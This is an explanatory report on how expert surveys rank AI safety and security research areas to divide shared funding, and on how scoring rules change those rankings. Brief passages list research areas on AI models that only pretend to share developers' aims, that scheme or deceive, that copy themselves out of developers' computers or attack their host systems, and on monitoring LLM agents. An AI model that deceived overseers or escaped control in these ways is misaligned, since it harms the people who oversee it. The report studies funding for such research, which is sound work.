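# Ranking AI risks by expert impact estimates to allocate shared research funding

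## Shared research programmes and what a ranking must decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses several kinds of risk. People may use AI systems to design weapons or break into computers. A system may come to pursue goals its developers never gave it, and large numbers of systems may interact in ways nobody planned. Research can reduce these risks, and governments, companies and foundations now fund some of it jointly. A *shared programme* is a research fund that several bodies pay into and that makes grants through a single process.

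Such a fund cannot pay for everything, so the people who run it have to choose among issue clusters. An *issue cluster* is a group of related problems or research questions that a funder treats as one unit when dividing a budget. Detecting collusion between AI systems might be one cluster, and defending against AI-assisted biological attack another. One way to choose is to ask specialists how much good it would do to fund each cluster, combine their answers into a score, and fund from the highest score down. The ordered list is an *impact-weighted ranking*. It is attractive for a fund with many contributors because they can all see the same numbers and the same rule. Whether it is adequate depends on what a shared programme has to decide.

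### Two programmes and their money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project. *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. The project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that by February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of that.

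The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, averaging roughly £450,000. The timetable in its *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the outcome of the first sift, which suggests that reviewers have little time for each proposal.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in February, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open in the summer. By mid-August the institute had posted a notice on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Whatever method it uses to divide money, a funder that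 counts on a later round to correct a poor first division may not get one.

The other programme is newer and narrower. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published on 11 June, announced a call of up to $10 million together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British public funder), with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by using software tools or negotiating with other agents for its user. The call is for research on what happens when millions of agents built by different organisations interact. Applications were due by 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce their choices in the autumn. They offer up to $300,000 for exploratory work and $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects,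 so ten of the largest grants would use up the fund.

### Clusters first, or projects first

A shared programme must decide which clusters to fund and which projects to fund within them. Impact-weighted ranking addresses only the choice of clusters. Programmes differ a good deal in how openly they make that choice.

The Alignment Project gave a full account of how it picked projects. Its assessors judged every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Staff then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. The 60 winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The criteria don't determine how much money each field should get. If a fund doesn't set those shares in advance, they depend on who applies and how well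 they write, so a field with many practised applicants can take most of the budget even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

Other funders choose the clusters before they read any proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund issued separate calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI systems generate), then gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. The multi-agent call falls between these approaches. Its backers fixed the theme and named four clusters within it, but reviewers weigh each proposal as a whole. The criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* include a project's potential impact and its "philanthropic fit", meaning whether some failure of markets, incentives or coordination makes companies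 unlikely to solve the problem themselves. A ranking of clusters would use both criteria too, but reviewers for this call apply them to one project at a time.

### How funders choose clusters now

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has set out its choice of clusters in unusual detail. It acted alone, so its call was no shared programme, but a shared programme would face the same task. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work on AI safety. Its staff, in consultation with technical advisers, drew up 21 research areas and sorted them into five clusters:

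- adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it;
- sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims;
- model transparency, which uses a model's internal workings to predict or change what it does;
- "trust from first principles", which seeks theories that predict a model's behaviour without a full understanding of its insides;
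- two areas that fitted none of the other clusters.

The funder called the areas on its list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said they were not an objective list of the most important ones. It still marked its preferences: eight areas have a star for special interest, three have a dagger for a high bar, and ten have no mark. These marks amount to a three-tier ranking based on staff judgement. Four of the starred areas are in adversarial machine learning, and both of the leftover areas have daggers.

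One of those daggers marks new research agendas for aligning superintelligent systems, that is, systems far more capable than people. In the same entry, Open Philanthropy calls it an important possibility that no approach now under discussion will suffice for such systems. Low expectations of what most applicants would achieve might therefore explain the high bar, but low stakes cannot. Open Philanthropy was also ready to raise the total substantially if good applications came in, and nobody can know the quality of applications when drawing up a list.

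The Alignment Project, by contrast, said that its research agenda deliberately concentrated on areas it believes the AI safety community underrates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and warns readers not to treat longer entries as more important. Much of the difference in length comes from where the staff and their collaborators have worked so far. A funder that wants to support underrated areas would have reason to distrust a survey of specialists, because if the community does underrate those areas, the survey will reproduce the ranking the funder hopes to correct.

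The backers of the multi-agent call supported their choice of theme with three recent papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which are behind the call. The Astralis Foundation also gives a written argument for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call of about $10 million that it is running with Macroscopic Ventures in the autumn of 2026. The argument is that countries other than the United States and China can help to make AI safer, for example by supplying chip technology or acting as neutral verifiers of agreements, and the call is for work on how they might do so.

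Current practice therefore relies partly on familiarity, contrarian judgement and argument, but it also includes some analysis of the kind a ranking requires. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the research training programme's placements with that funder. The tasks include interviewing outside experts and writing assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grantmaking projects. Impact-weighted ranking would turn such assessments into numbers for a whole list, as researchers have already done in surveys of expert panels.

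### The quantities behind a ranking

*Importance* is how much harm the world would avoid if researchers solved the problems in a cluster. *Tractability* is how much progress a given sum of money would buy there. *Neglectedness* is how little work the cluster already receives. Neglectedness matters to a funder only as a sign of what extra money would add. The first researchers in a field can take up the most promising questions, which leaves less promising ones for those who come later.

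Let V be the importance of a cluster, and let s(y) be the share of its problems that researchers have solved after total worldwide spending of y. The harm averted so far is V × s(y). The *marginal return*, the benefit of the next unit of money, is V × s′(y), where s′(y) is the slope of the curve at the present level of spending. V represents importance, and the slope represents tractability. Neglectedness matters because the slope is usually steeper where y is small. However, a cluster may receive little work because nobody knows how to begin, in which case the slope is shallow.

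Marginal return differs from average return, which is the total benefit divided by the total amount spent. A cluster in which past work achieved a great deal can have a high average return but a low marginal return, because the cheap gains are gone. Experts who give a cluster a high score for "impact" may be rating its importance, its record or the value of spending another million pounds on it. A programme with another million pounds to spend needs only the last of these.

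### The problem that a budget has to solve

Suppose that a programme has a budget B and n clusters. Write xᵢ for the sum it gives to cluster i, and fᵢ(xᵢ) for the harm which that sum averts, over and above what other funders' money achieves. In the ideal case the programme chooses the sums so that

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

is as large as possible, while the sums add up to B and none is negative.

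If each f rises with more money but ever more slowly, the best division gives the same marginal return in every cluster that receives money. In symbols, fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for all of these clusters, and fᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for any cluster that receives nothing. If the last pound in cluster A averts more harm than the last pound in cluster B, moving a pound from B to A raises the total harm averted. Each further pound moved lowers the return in A and raises it in B, until the two are equal and moving more money would not help. The common value λ is the harm averted by the last pound in any funded cluster, so it is also about how much more harm the programme would avert if contributors added a pound to the budget.

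To find the best division of its budget, the programme needs to know how far apart the clusters are and how quickly returns fall in each, and a ranked list leaves out both. Suppose the returns from each of two clusters follow a√x, where x is the money it receives and a differs between the clusters, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best division gives each cluster a share in proportion to a². If a is 2 for the first cluster and 1 for the second, the first should get 80 per cent of the budget. If a is 1.1 and 1, the first should get about 55 per cent, although the order is the same.

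A ranking alone is almost enough in one case, when the budget is so small that spending it barely lowers the marginal return in any cluster. The whole budget should then go to the cluster with the highest marginal return, so the funder needs to identify only that cluster. The ranking must be by marginal return at current spending, since the most important cluster may not have the highest marginal return. But a programme that distributes tens of millions of pounds in a young field can hardly assume that its spending leaves returns unchanged.

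The ideal problem also makes two assumptions that real programmes break. The first is that money spent on one cluster does not affect what money achieves in another. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for the multi-agent call, begins with a cluster on realistic test environments. The other three clusters (how groups of agents behave, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and oversight methods) should build on it, because researchers can hardly evaluate or compare their results without such environments. Experts who scored each cluster by the harm it averts directly might put the test environments last, although a pound spent there could raise the value of every pound spent on the rest. The condition of equal marginal returns still holds if one counts these effects on other clusters, but then nobody can score a cluster on its own.

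The other assumption is that each extra pound achieves less than the one before. But a new research organisation needs staff and computing before it produces anything, so half of its starting cost may buy much less than half of its results. In such a cluster, funders often have to choose between giving a substantial sum and giving nothing, and equal marginal returns no longer guarantee the best division of the money.

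### Why the returns are hard to estimate

Even a programme with the right equations would have to fill them with numbers, and four features of AI risk get in the way.

The largest harms have few or no precedents, so anyone estimating the chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI has to extrapolate from smaller failures and laboratory experiments. Open Philanthropy's call described the misalignment that most concerned the funder as speculative, and the reasons to expect it as plausible but inconclusive. In the multi-agent field, Google DeepMind acknowledged that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents do not yet exist.

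Specialists also disagree about mechanisms, and the value of a cluster can depend entirely on who is right. Open Philanthropy argued that many techniques that might make the first human-level systems safe would probably fail for much more capable ones, because the techniques rely on the system being unable to outwit its overseers. Work on those techniques is very valuable if the dangerous period comes early, but much less so if it comes late. OpenAI explained its gift to the Alignment Project in a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It argued that future breakthroughs may change the shape of the alignment problem, so funders should support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

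People would still disagree over values even if the mechanisms were clear. They differ on how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against frequent lesser harms, or people now alive against later generations. Two experts can therefore agree on every probability and still rank the clusters differently, and more data would not resolve that disagreement.

Finally, funders seldom observe the effect of research on risk. They can count papers and see whether a technique works in tests, but they cannot tell whether a disaster would have happened without the grant. Weather forecasters improve because they can check their forecasts against the weather each day, whereas an expert who overrates a cluster may never find out. Experts face *deep uncertainty* when they do not agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, as is the case for much of what these programmes study.

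### Three tests for the method

No method will estimate such returns exactly, so it is fairer and more useful to judge expert ranking by whether it improves a shared programme than by whether its numbers are exact. That judgement rests on three tests.

A programme could split its budget equally among clusters, let its staff choose, or fund the best proposals in any cluster. These rules require few resources. Expert scoring takes up the time of specialists, often the same people the programme needs as reviewers, so it must divide the budget better than the simpler rules would, and by enough to justify that time.

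A ranking also has to remain useful when its scores are wrong. Swapping two clusters with nearly equal marginal returns does little damage, but spending most of the budget on a cluster whose score was far too high does a lot. The ranking can be judged by how much harm reduction the programme loses when the scores contain errors of the usual size.

The contributors also have to accept the result, though how firmly they commit to it can vary. OpenAI accepted the Alignment Project's process in advance by declaring that its money would not influence how projects are selected. In the multi-agent call, the backers consider applications jointly, but a particular funder or group of funders then pays for each project and may attach its own conditions. A cluster could therefore rank first and still receive nothing if none of the backers wanted to pay for it.

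## How two expert panels ranked AI research areas

Two research teams have asked specialists to score AI research areas for impact and published the resulting rankings. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed researchers on technical work. In 2026, a team from Irregular (a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers), the research institute RAND and several other organisations ran a similar exercise for AI security. Both teams wrote for funders but had no money to distribute themselves.

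*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. It ranks risks by how dangerous they seem but doesn't estimate how much anyone could reduce them. A funder would also need to know where money helps, which both of the panels below tried to estimate.

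### The survey of 105 sub-areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. The first version of the list came largely from a 2024 review of open problems with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and about 15 specialists helped revise it. Many of the sub-areas are about the size of an issue cluster. Two examples are data-centre security and debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning while a human judges.

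The team invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors whose papers it had chosen to illustrate each sub-area, and 53 took part. Respondents picked the categories closest to their expertise and rated only the sub-areas within them. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they produced 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per sub-area.

For each sub-area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

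- *Importance*: resolving the sub-area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact of more than $10 billion.
- *Tractability*: an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's underlying challenges.

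The tractability question specifies a sum and a deadline, which makes it similar to the question a shared programme faces. Because it asks about additional money, respondents could give a lower score to a field that already had plenty, and the survey has no separate score for neglectedness. But the answers measure agreement and give little information about the size of the reduction in risk. Two experts who are sure that an area would cut the risk "significantly" will both give it a 5, even if one expects a cut of a tenth and the other a cut of a half.

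O'Brien and colleagues then gave each sub-area a score:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. They multiplied the two means because they thought an area should rate well on both scales to deserve priority. The product has the same form as the marginal return, V × s′(y), but it would be proportional to harm averted only if a rating of 4 meant twice as much as a rating of 2 on both scales.

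Sub-areas with fewer than three ratings on either question received no place in the ranking. This rule removed 29 of the 105, including every sub-area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than LLMs. It also removed tests of how well AI systems can do AI research themselves. The five highest scores among the remaining 76 were these, with the number of raters in brackets:

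| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new abilities and how they scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of persuasion, deception, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring and overseeing LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
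| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

An *evaluation* here is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The top area is about forecasting the new abilities that appear as developers build larger models. It got a perfect score for importance because all three people who rated it chose "strongly agree", but with so few raters an area can easily come first by luck.

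Practical work nonetheless tended to rank above theory. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as dealing with evaluation, detection or monitoring. All the sub-areas on interactions among several AI agents ranked in the top 30, while most of the lowest-ranked sub-areas were on the mathematical theory of deep learning. Experts also agreed most about the practical work. Ratings varied least for the sub-area on detecting abilities that earlier tests had missed, which ranked sixth and was rated for importance by 16 experts, more than any other sub-area.

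### A rule that the list does not follow

O'Brien and colleagues write that they kept only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both scales, and that 15 remained. But two of the 15 have a mean below 4 for tractability. Safety in multi-agent interactions, ranked 11th, has a mean of 3.86, and mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning, ranked 12th, has 3.50.

In the full results, exactly 15 areas satisfy the rule: those ranked 1 to 10, 13 to 16, and 19. The printed list instead gives the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the rule would have replaced the two areas with transparency and communication protocols (16th) and pluralistic value alignment (19th), which is work on AI systems that respect several sets of values at once. Elsewhere the survey describes evaluation methodology as the 12th-highest area. The table ranks it 14th, but it would be 12th among the areas that satisfy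 the rule. This may be a coincidence, because another rank in the same discussion is off by one and the rule doesn't explain that error.

The slip changes only two entries near the end of the list, but for a programme with money for 15 clusters, it would determine which two got nothing. Choosing between a threshold and a plain ordering is a policy decision. A threshold excludes any area where most raters think $10 million would make little difference, while a plain ordering lets very high importance make up for that.

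### Areas that are important but hard

Understanding how LLMs reason is also on a second list, of areas with high importance but much lower tractability. There are eight such areas according to the summary, but nine in the table. The largest gap is in access control and interface hardening, which means limiting who can reach a model and by what route, with an importance of 4.75 and a tractability of 2.75. The list also includes supply-chain integrity, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers.

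O'Brien and colleagues think these problems probably need larger programmes over several years. They recommend coordinated initiatives on AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure, costing more than $10 million over two to five years. A low tractability score in this survey therefore applies only to the sum and deadline the survey specified. Funders cannot tell from the score whether money achieves little in an area or $10 million is below the minimum useful amount. The difference matters to a shared programme because several contributors together may reach a minimum that none could reach alone.

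The promise score also doesn't distinguish hard areas from disputed ones. Access control and research on AI architectures with mathematically verifiable safety both scored 13.06. Access control got that score because raters thought it vital but hard to advance with the money on offer. The architecture research had the highest variance in the survey, with 12 raters deeply split on both its importance and its tractability. A funder might give access control a larger grant, but run a small trial of the architecture research or try to find out why the experts disagree about it.

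### The security panel

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) built their ranking from a series of small panels. They use "AI security" broadly to cover protecting AI systems from attack, containing AI agents that might do damage, and using AI to defend other systems.

The researchers began with five interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) proposed more. Merging duplicates left 68. Participants individually rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. In interviews of about an hour, seven other experts scored the effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work, counting only efforts aimed at the specific project and large enough to make substantial progress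 on it.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team replaced them with new values:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Gekker and colleagues say that these values better reflect the descriptions in the scoring guide given to participants. The change gives the top rating much more weight. A project that ten experts all rate 4 has a mean importance of 10. If three of them rate it 5 instead, the mean rises to 37.

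The second measure, cost-effectiveness (CE), combines all three kinds of data:

CE = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Cost" here includes money, organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of implementation, so the result is not a return per dollar. The +1 represents the new effort that someone might set up. Gekker and colleagues reason that if n efforts already exist and nothing is known about their relative quality, each of the n + 1 efforts can expect an equal share of the credit, 1/(n + 1). With importance and effort held constant, a project nobody has started scores ten times as high as one with nine efforts under way.

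The factor 1/(n + 1) supplies the neglectedness term missing from the survey, but it does so by giving each effort an equal share of the credit. That share is an average return, which overstates the marginal return if returns diminish. The factor does measure a marginal return in the special case where total benefit grows with the logarithm of n + 1, because the slope of that curve is 1/(n + 1). The formula also counts efforts instead of money, so a large laboratory programme and a modest academic project count equally once both pass the size test.

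### Two nearly separate top tens

The two measures produce very different lists. In order of the published scores, they run as follows:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI (46.89) | Public hub of security guidance (2.29) |
| 2 | Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI developers (46.75) | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems (1.74) |
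| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for elite security red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Recommendations for incident response (1.00) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public–private partnerships for secure AI (38.50) | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems (0.65) |
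| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents (37.89) | Protocols for reporting incidents (0.59) |
| 8 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Analysis linking AI capabilities to effects on society (0.53) |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific dangerous actions (35.20) | Shared taxonomy of terms (0.51) |

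Only auditing protocols appear in both columns. The left-hand column is full of national policy, new hardware and difficult research, while most of the right-hand column is documents that a small team could write. The security guidance hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, but its importance score is 8.75, less than a quarter of the lowest score in the left-hand column. It may well be an excellent use of a small sum, but it could hardly absorb much more, and the ratio doesn't show how much funding it could take before returns run out.

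Gekker and colleagues' table of the ten most cost-effective areas differs from the right-hand column. It omits auditing protocols and lists background checks for staff with sensitive access, which scored 0.48 and ranked 11th, in last place. A footnote refers readers to the team's selection method. The team says it took the top ten on each measure, merged three similar projects on information sharing into one, and then added the 11th-ranked project to restore the balance between the measures.

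That account explains why background checks were added better than why auditing was dropped. The most likely reason is that auditing was already among the most important areas, although information sharing and the risk framework for AI agents appear in both tables in the paper's summary. The account also counts the risk framework among the ten most important projects and then calls it the 11th. The framework's score of 33.14 and the arithmetic both support 11th place. Two top tens with one project in common contain 19 projects, the merger reduces these to 17, and background checks bring the total to the 18 areas in the final agenda.

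Auditing protocols still have their own section in that agenda. But a funder who read only the cost-effectiveness table would miss the project with the second-highest score, the only one in the top ten on both measures.

Where the two panels considered similar work, they agreed more than their rankings suggest. Both included confidential computing, which protects code, data and model weights in secure hardware while they are in use. The survey's respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and it ranked 23rd of 76. In the security panel it ranked fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Both groups seem to have thought it very valuable and hard to do. Mean tractability in the survey ranged only from 2.33 to 4.33, so difficulty could not lower a score much. In the security panel, effort and existing work together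 could divide a score by hundreds.

### What the teams claim and who has used the results

Both teams say their numbers are provisional. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that the 53 respondents may not represent the field, that specialists may have favoured their own subjects, and that the two-year horizon counts against long-term work. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions not on the list. Gekker and colleagues call their agenda a first draft. They acknowledge that they recruited through professional networks and had small panels, that the new importance values may amplify extreme ratings, and that their search could not find confidential work inside companies and governments.

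O'Brien and colleagues recommend that over the next two years funders support independent tests of dangerous capabilities, "scalable oversight tools" and test environments for groups of agents. The ranking supports the first and last of these. It supports scalable oversight tools only if the term means monitoring LLM agents, which ranked fourth, because the five sub-areas in the survey's own category of scalable oversight ranked between 32nd and 69th. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a web summary of the results, suggests that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider directly funding the most promising areas. IAPS also mentioned the survey in its *Response to OSTP RFI*, which advised the White House science office on a national research plan for AI.

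That is advocacy by the survey's publisher. No funder appears to have said publicly that it divided a budget according to either ranking. The $10 million multi-agent call of June 2026 matches one of the survey's strongest results, but its backers justified the theme with papers from their own organisations. Schmidt Sciences, another funder, drew on experts in universities, industry and non-profit bodies for its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). It offers the agenda's questions as a non-exhaustive guide to what is in scope and welcomes proposals that match none of them exactly. The rankings have therefore not yet been shown to divide money better than simpler rules do, which is the test that matters most to a shared programme.

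### The case for an explicit order

The main argument for ranking research areas is that, without one, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, and crowd out less publicised work that would achieve more. O'Brien and colleagues, who argue this, point out that several good overviews describe the field's research directions but none tries to rank them. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1968 described how scientists who are already famous get more credit than others for similar work. If every area has a score, funders at least consider the obscure ones, and anyone who wants to fund the 40th area before the fifth has to explain which score they think is wrong.

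Explicit scores also let outsiders find mistakes. Because the survey's figures are public, anyone can see that two entries in its top 15 break the stated rule, or that auditing protocols are missing from a list where their score would put them second. Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers have no numbers behind them, so an outsider can disagree with a star but cannot trace it to a judgement about importance or tractability and dispute that. Explicit scores are therefore an advantage in a fund with several contributors, since each can find the exact input it objects to.

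The survey may correct for visibility less than claimed, for two reasons. First, the choice of experts can itself favour visible topics. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written prominent papers, and they acknowledge that the many machine-learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in that field. Second, topics that attracted few raters received no score, and a reader who works down from the top will treat a missing score much like a low one. The survey may therefore do more to offset the influence of famous laboratories than that of fashionable fields.

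The second is that a panel can publish its scores without its reasons. The survey collected written comments, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss them for four areas, but they leave a fuller study of the experts' reasoning to later work. The security workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Its organisers published scores for 20 of the 68 projects, so readers cannot check how narrowly most of the others missed the agenda. The agenda includes an argument for each area, but individual specialists wrote these arguments after the panel had voted and relied partly on their own knowledge, so they may not be the panel's reasons.

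### Priorities without ranks

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the survey, lists agreed priorities without ranking them. A committee of eight experts drafted it from an international scientific report and more than a dozen earlier frameworks. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. After several rounds of comments, the organisers kept the points on which diverse researchers broadly agreed.

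The result groups technical research under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It does not score or rank the subjects, which probably made agreement easier, since people can agree that two subjects belong on a list without agreeing which should get the next million dollars. But a funder who cannot afford everything on the list gets no guidance from it on what to choose.

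*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth heading, on preparing society for failures and misuse, and identifies the directions experts consider most urgent in each of seven policy areas. Its organisers hope it will inform research funding. It still gives no scores, but some entries include the kind of judgement needed to score tractability. For example, it describes the science on child safety as comparatively mature and identifies standards and adoption as the main obstacle. A funder could conclude that more basic research there would add little and also see why, whereas a mean rating of 3.2 would not give the reason.

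Readers can also take the order of an unranked list as a ranking, even though nobody voted on it. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) observes that the new edition moves cyber misuse "to the front of the risks", ahead of biosecurity and child safety. Cyber misuse does come first in the new edition, but the text never states that its order reflects priority. The forum now plans a joint research roadmap for public and philanthropic funders in this field, with first results due in November 2026. It reports that no shared map exists of who funds what, which makes neglectedness harder to measure in any ranking.

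One of the researchers it consulted doubted that choosing topics was the bottleneck. This researcher said that "we already broadly know what we need to study" but that the field lacks a shared foundation that would make studies reproducible, comparable and safe to run at scale. Neither team designed its list to capture that kind of need, which resembles the need for test environments in multi-agent research.

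## How the list and the scoring rule change the order

Before the experts answer any questions, the organisers of a ranking decide how to divide the clusters, what to ask about each one, and how to turn the answers into a score. Other organisers could reasonably decide differently. The two panels published enough data to recalculate parts of their rankings using different decisions but the same expert answers, and doing so moves some clusters far up or down the list.

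### The gap between a 4 and a 5

Suppose ten raters score two clusters from 1 to 5. All ten give cluster A a 4. Three give cluster B a 5 and the other seven give it a 3. A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.6. The organisers of the security panel replaced ratings of 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, and on that scale B leads by 30.7 to 10. If the other two values stayed the same, B would lead with any value above 31 for a 5.

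The step from 4 to 5 takes up 90 of the 110 points on the new scale, as Gekker and colleagues point out, so a project's mean depends mostly on how many raters gave it a 5. They published means and standard deviations on this scale for 20 projects. Those figures are enough to work out the original ratings of the ten projects with the highest importance:

| Project | Published score | Raters who gave a 5 | Mean on 1–5 |
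|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 4 of 9 | 4.00 |
| Government threat intelligence for developers | 46.75 | 5 of 12 | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 5 of 12 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4 of 11 | 4.36 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 4 of 11 | 4.09 |
| Public–private partnerships | 38.50 | 4 of 12 | 4.17 |
| Organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 3 of 9 | 4.00 |
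| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 4 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 4 of 13 | 4.00 |
| Provable prevention of dangerous actions | 35.20 | 3 of 10 | 4.10 |

The published order follows the share of fives throughout. On the original scale, the deterrence strategy, which two raters marked 3 and one marked 2, would drop from first to joint seventh of these ten. Confidential computing, which every rater marked 4 or 5, would rise from fourth to first. Auditing protocols would drop off the importance list because at least 13 projects would rank above it. Some of the 48 projects without published scores might enter the list. A project that every rater marked 4 would tie with the deterrence strategy at 4.00 on the original scale, but would have scored only 10 on the new one.

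The conversion is defensible, because a plain average assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is worth no more than the step from 1 to 2. That is hard to believe if the best projects do many times as much good as ordinary ones. But the value of 100 for a 5 is a round number that somebody picked, and the deterrence strategy comes first only if a 5 is worth more than 95. If a 5 were worth 90, government threat intelligence would have come first.

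### Multiplying ratings

The 2025 survey has a different weakness, in that its ranking can depend on how the answers are numbered. It multiplies mean importance by mean tractability, with answers numbered from 1 to 5, though 0 to 4 would have been just as natural. On the published numbering, mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning (means of 5.00 and 3.50) narrowly leads evaluation methodology (4.14 and 4.20), by 17.50 to 17.40. Numbering from 0 to 4 lowers every mean by 1 and reverses the order, with evaluation methodology at about 10.05 (3.14 × 3.20) and LLM reasoning at 10.00 (4.00 × 2.50).

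Subtracting 1 from both means changes the product I × T into I × T − (I + T) + 1. When two areas have the same product, the one with the more uneven pair of means has the larger sum, so it loses more. Areas that raters thought vital but hard therefore fall in the ranking. Access control, with means of 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, drops from 44th to 48th. The value assigned to "strongly disagree" therefore affects how far high importance can make up for low tractability.

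The underlying problem is that the ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they put answers in order but don't measure the distance between them or have a true zero. Lives and dollars do have a true zero, and converting dollars to pounds multiplies every product by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Changing the numbers assigned to degrees of agreement may not preserve the order.

Risk analysts have argued for years about how scoring affects rankings because of the *risk matrix*, a table that assigns each hazard a priority level based on ratings of its frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe,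 it can do worse than picking at random. Cox concluded that no one can allocate resources effectively from the categories alone.

In his example of the worst case, each hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity, and both scales are split into low and high at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.40 and frequency 0.35 is low on both scales, so it is rated a low risk, and the product of the two numbers is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.60 and frequency 0.15 is high on one scale, so it is rated a medium risk, but its product is only 0.09. Every hazard rated medium in this example is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

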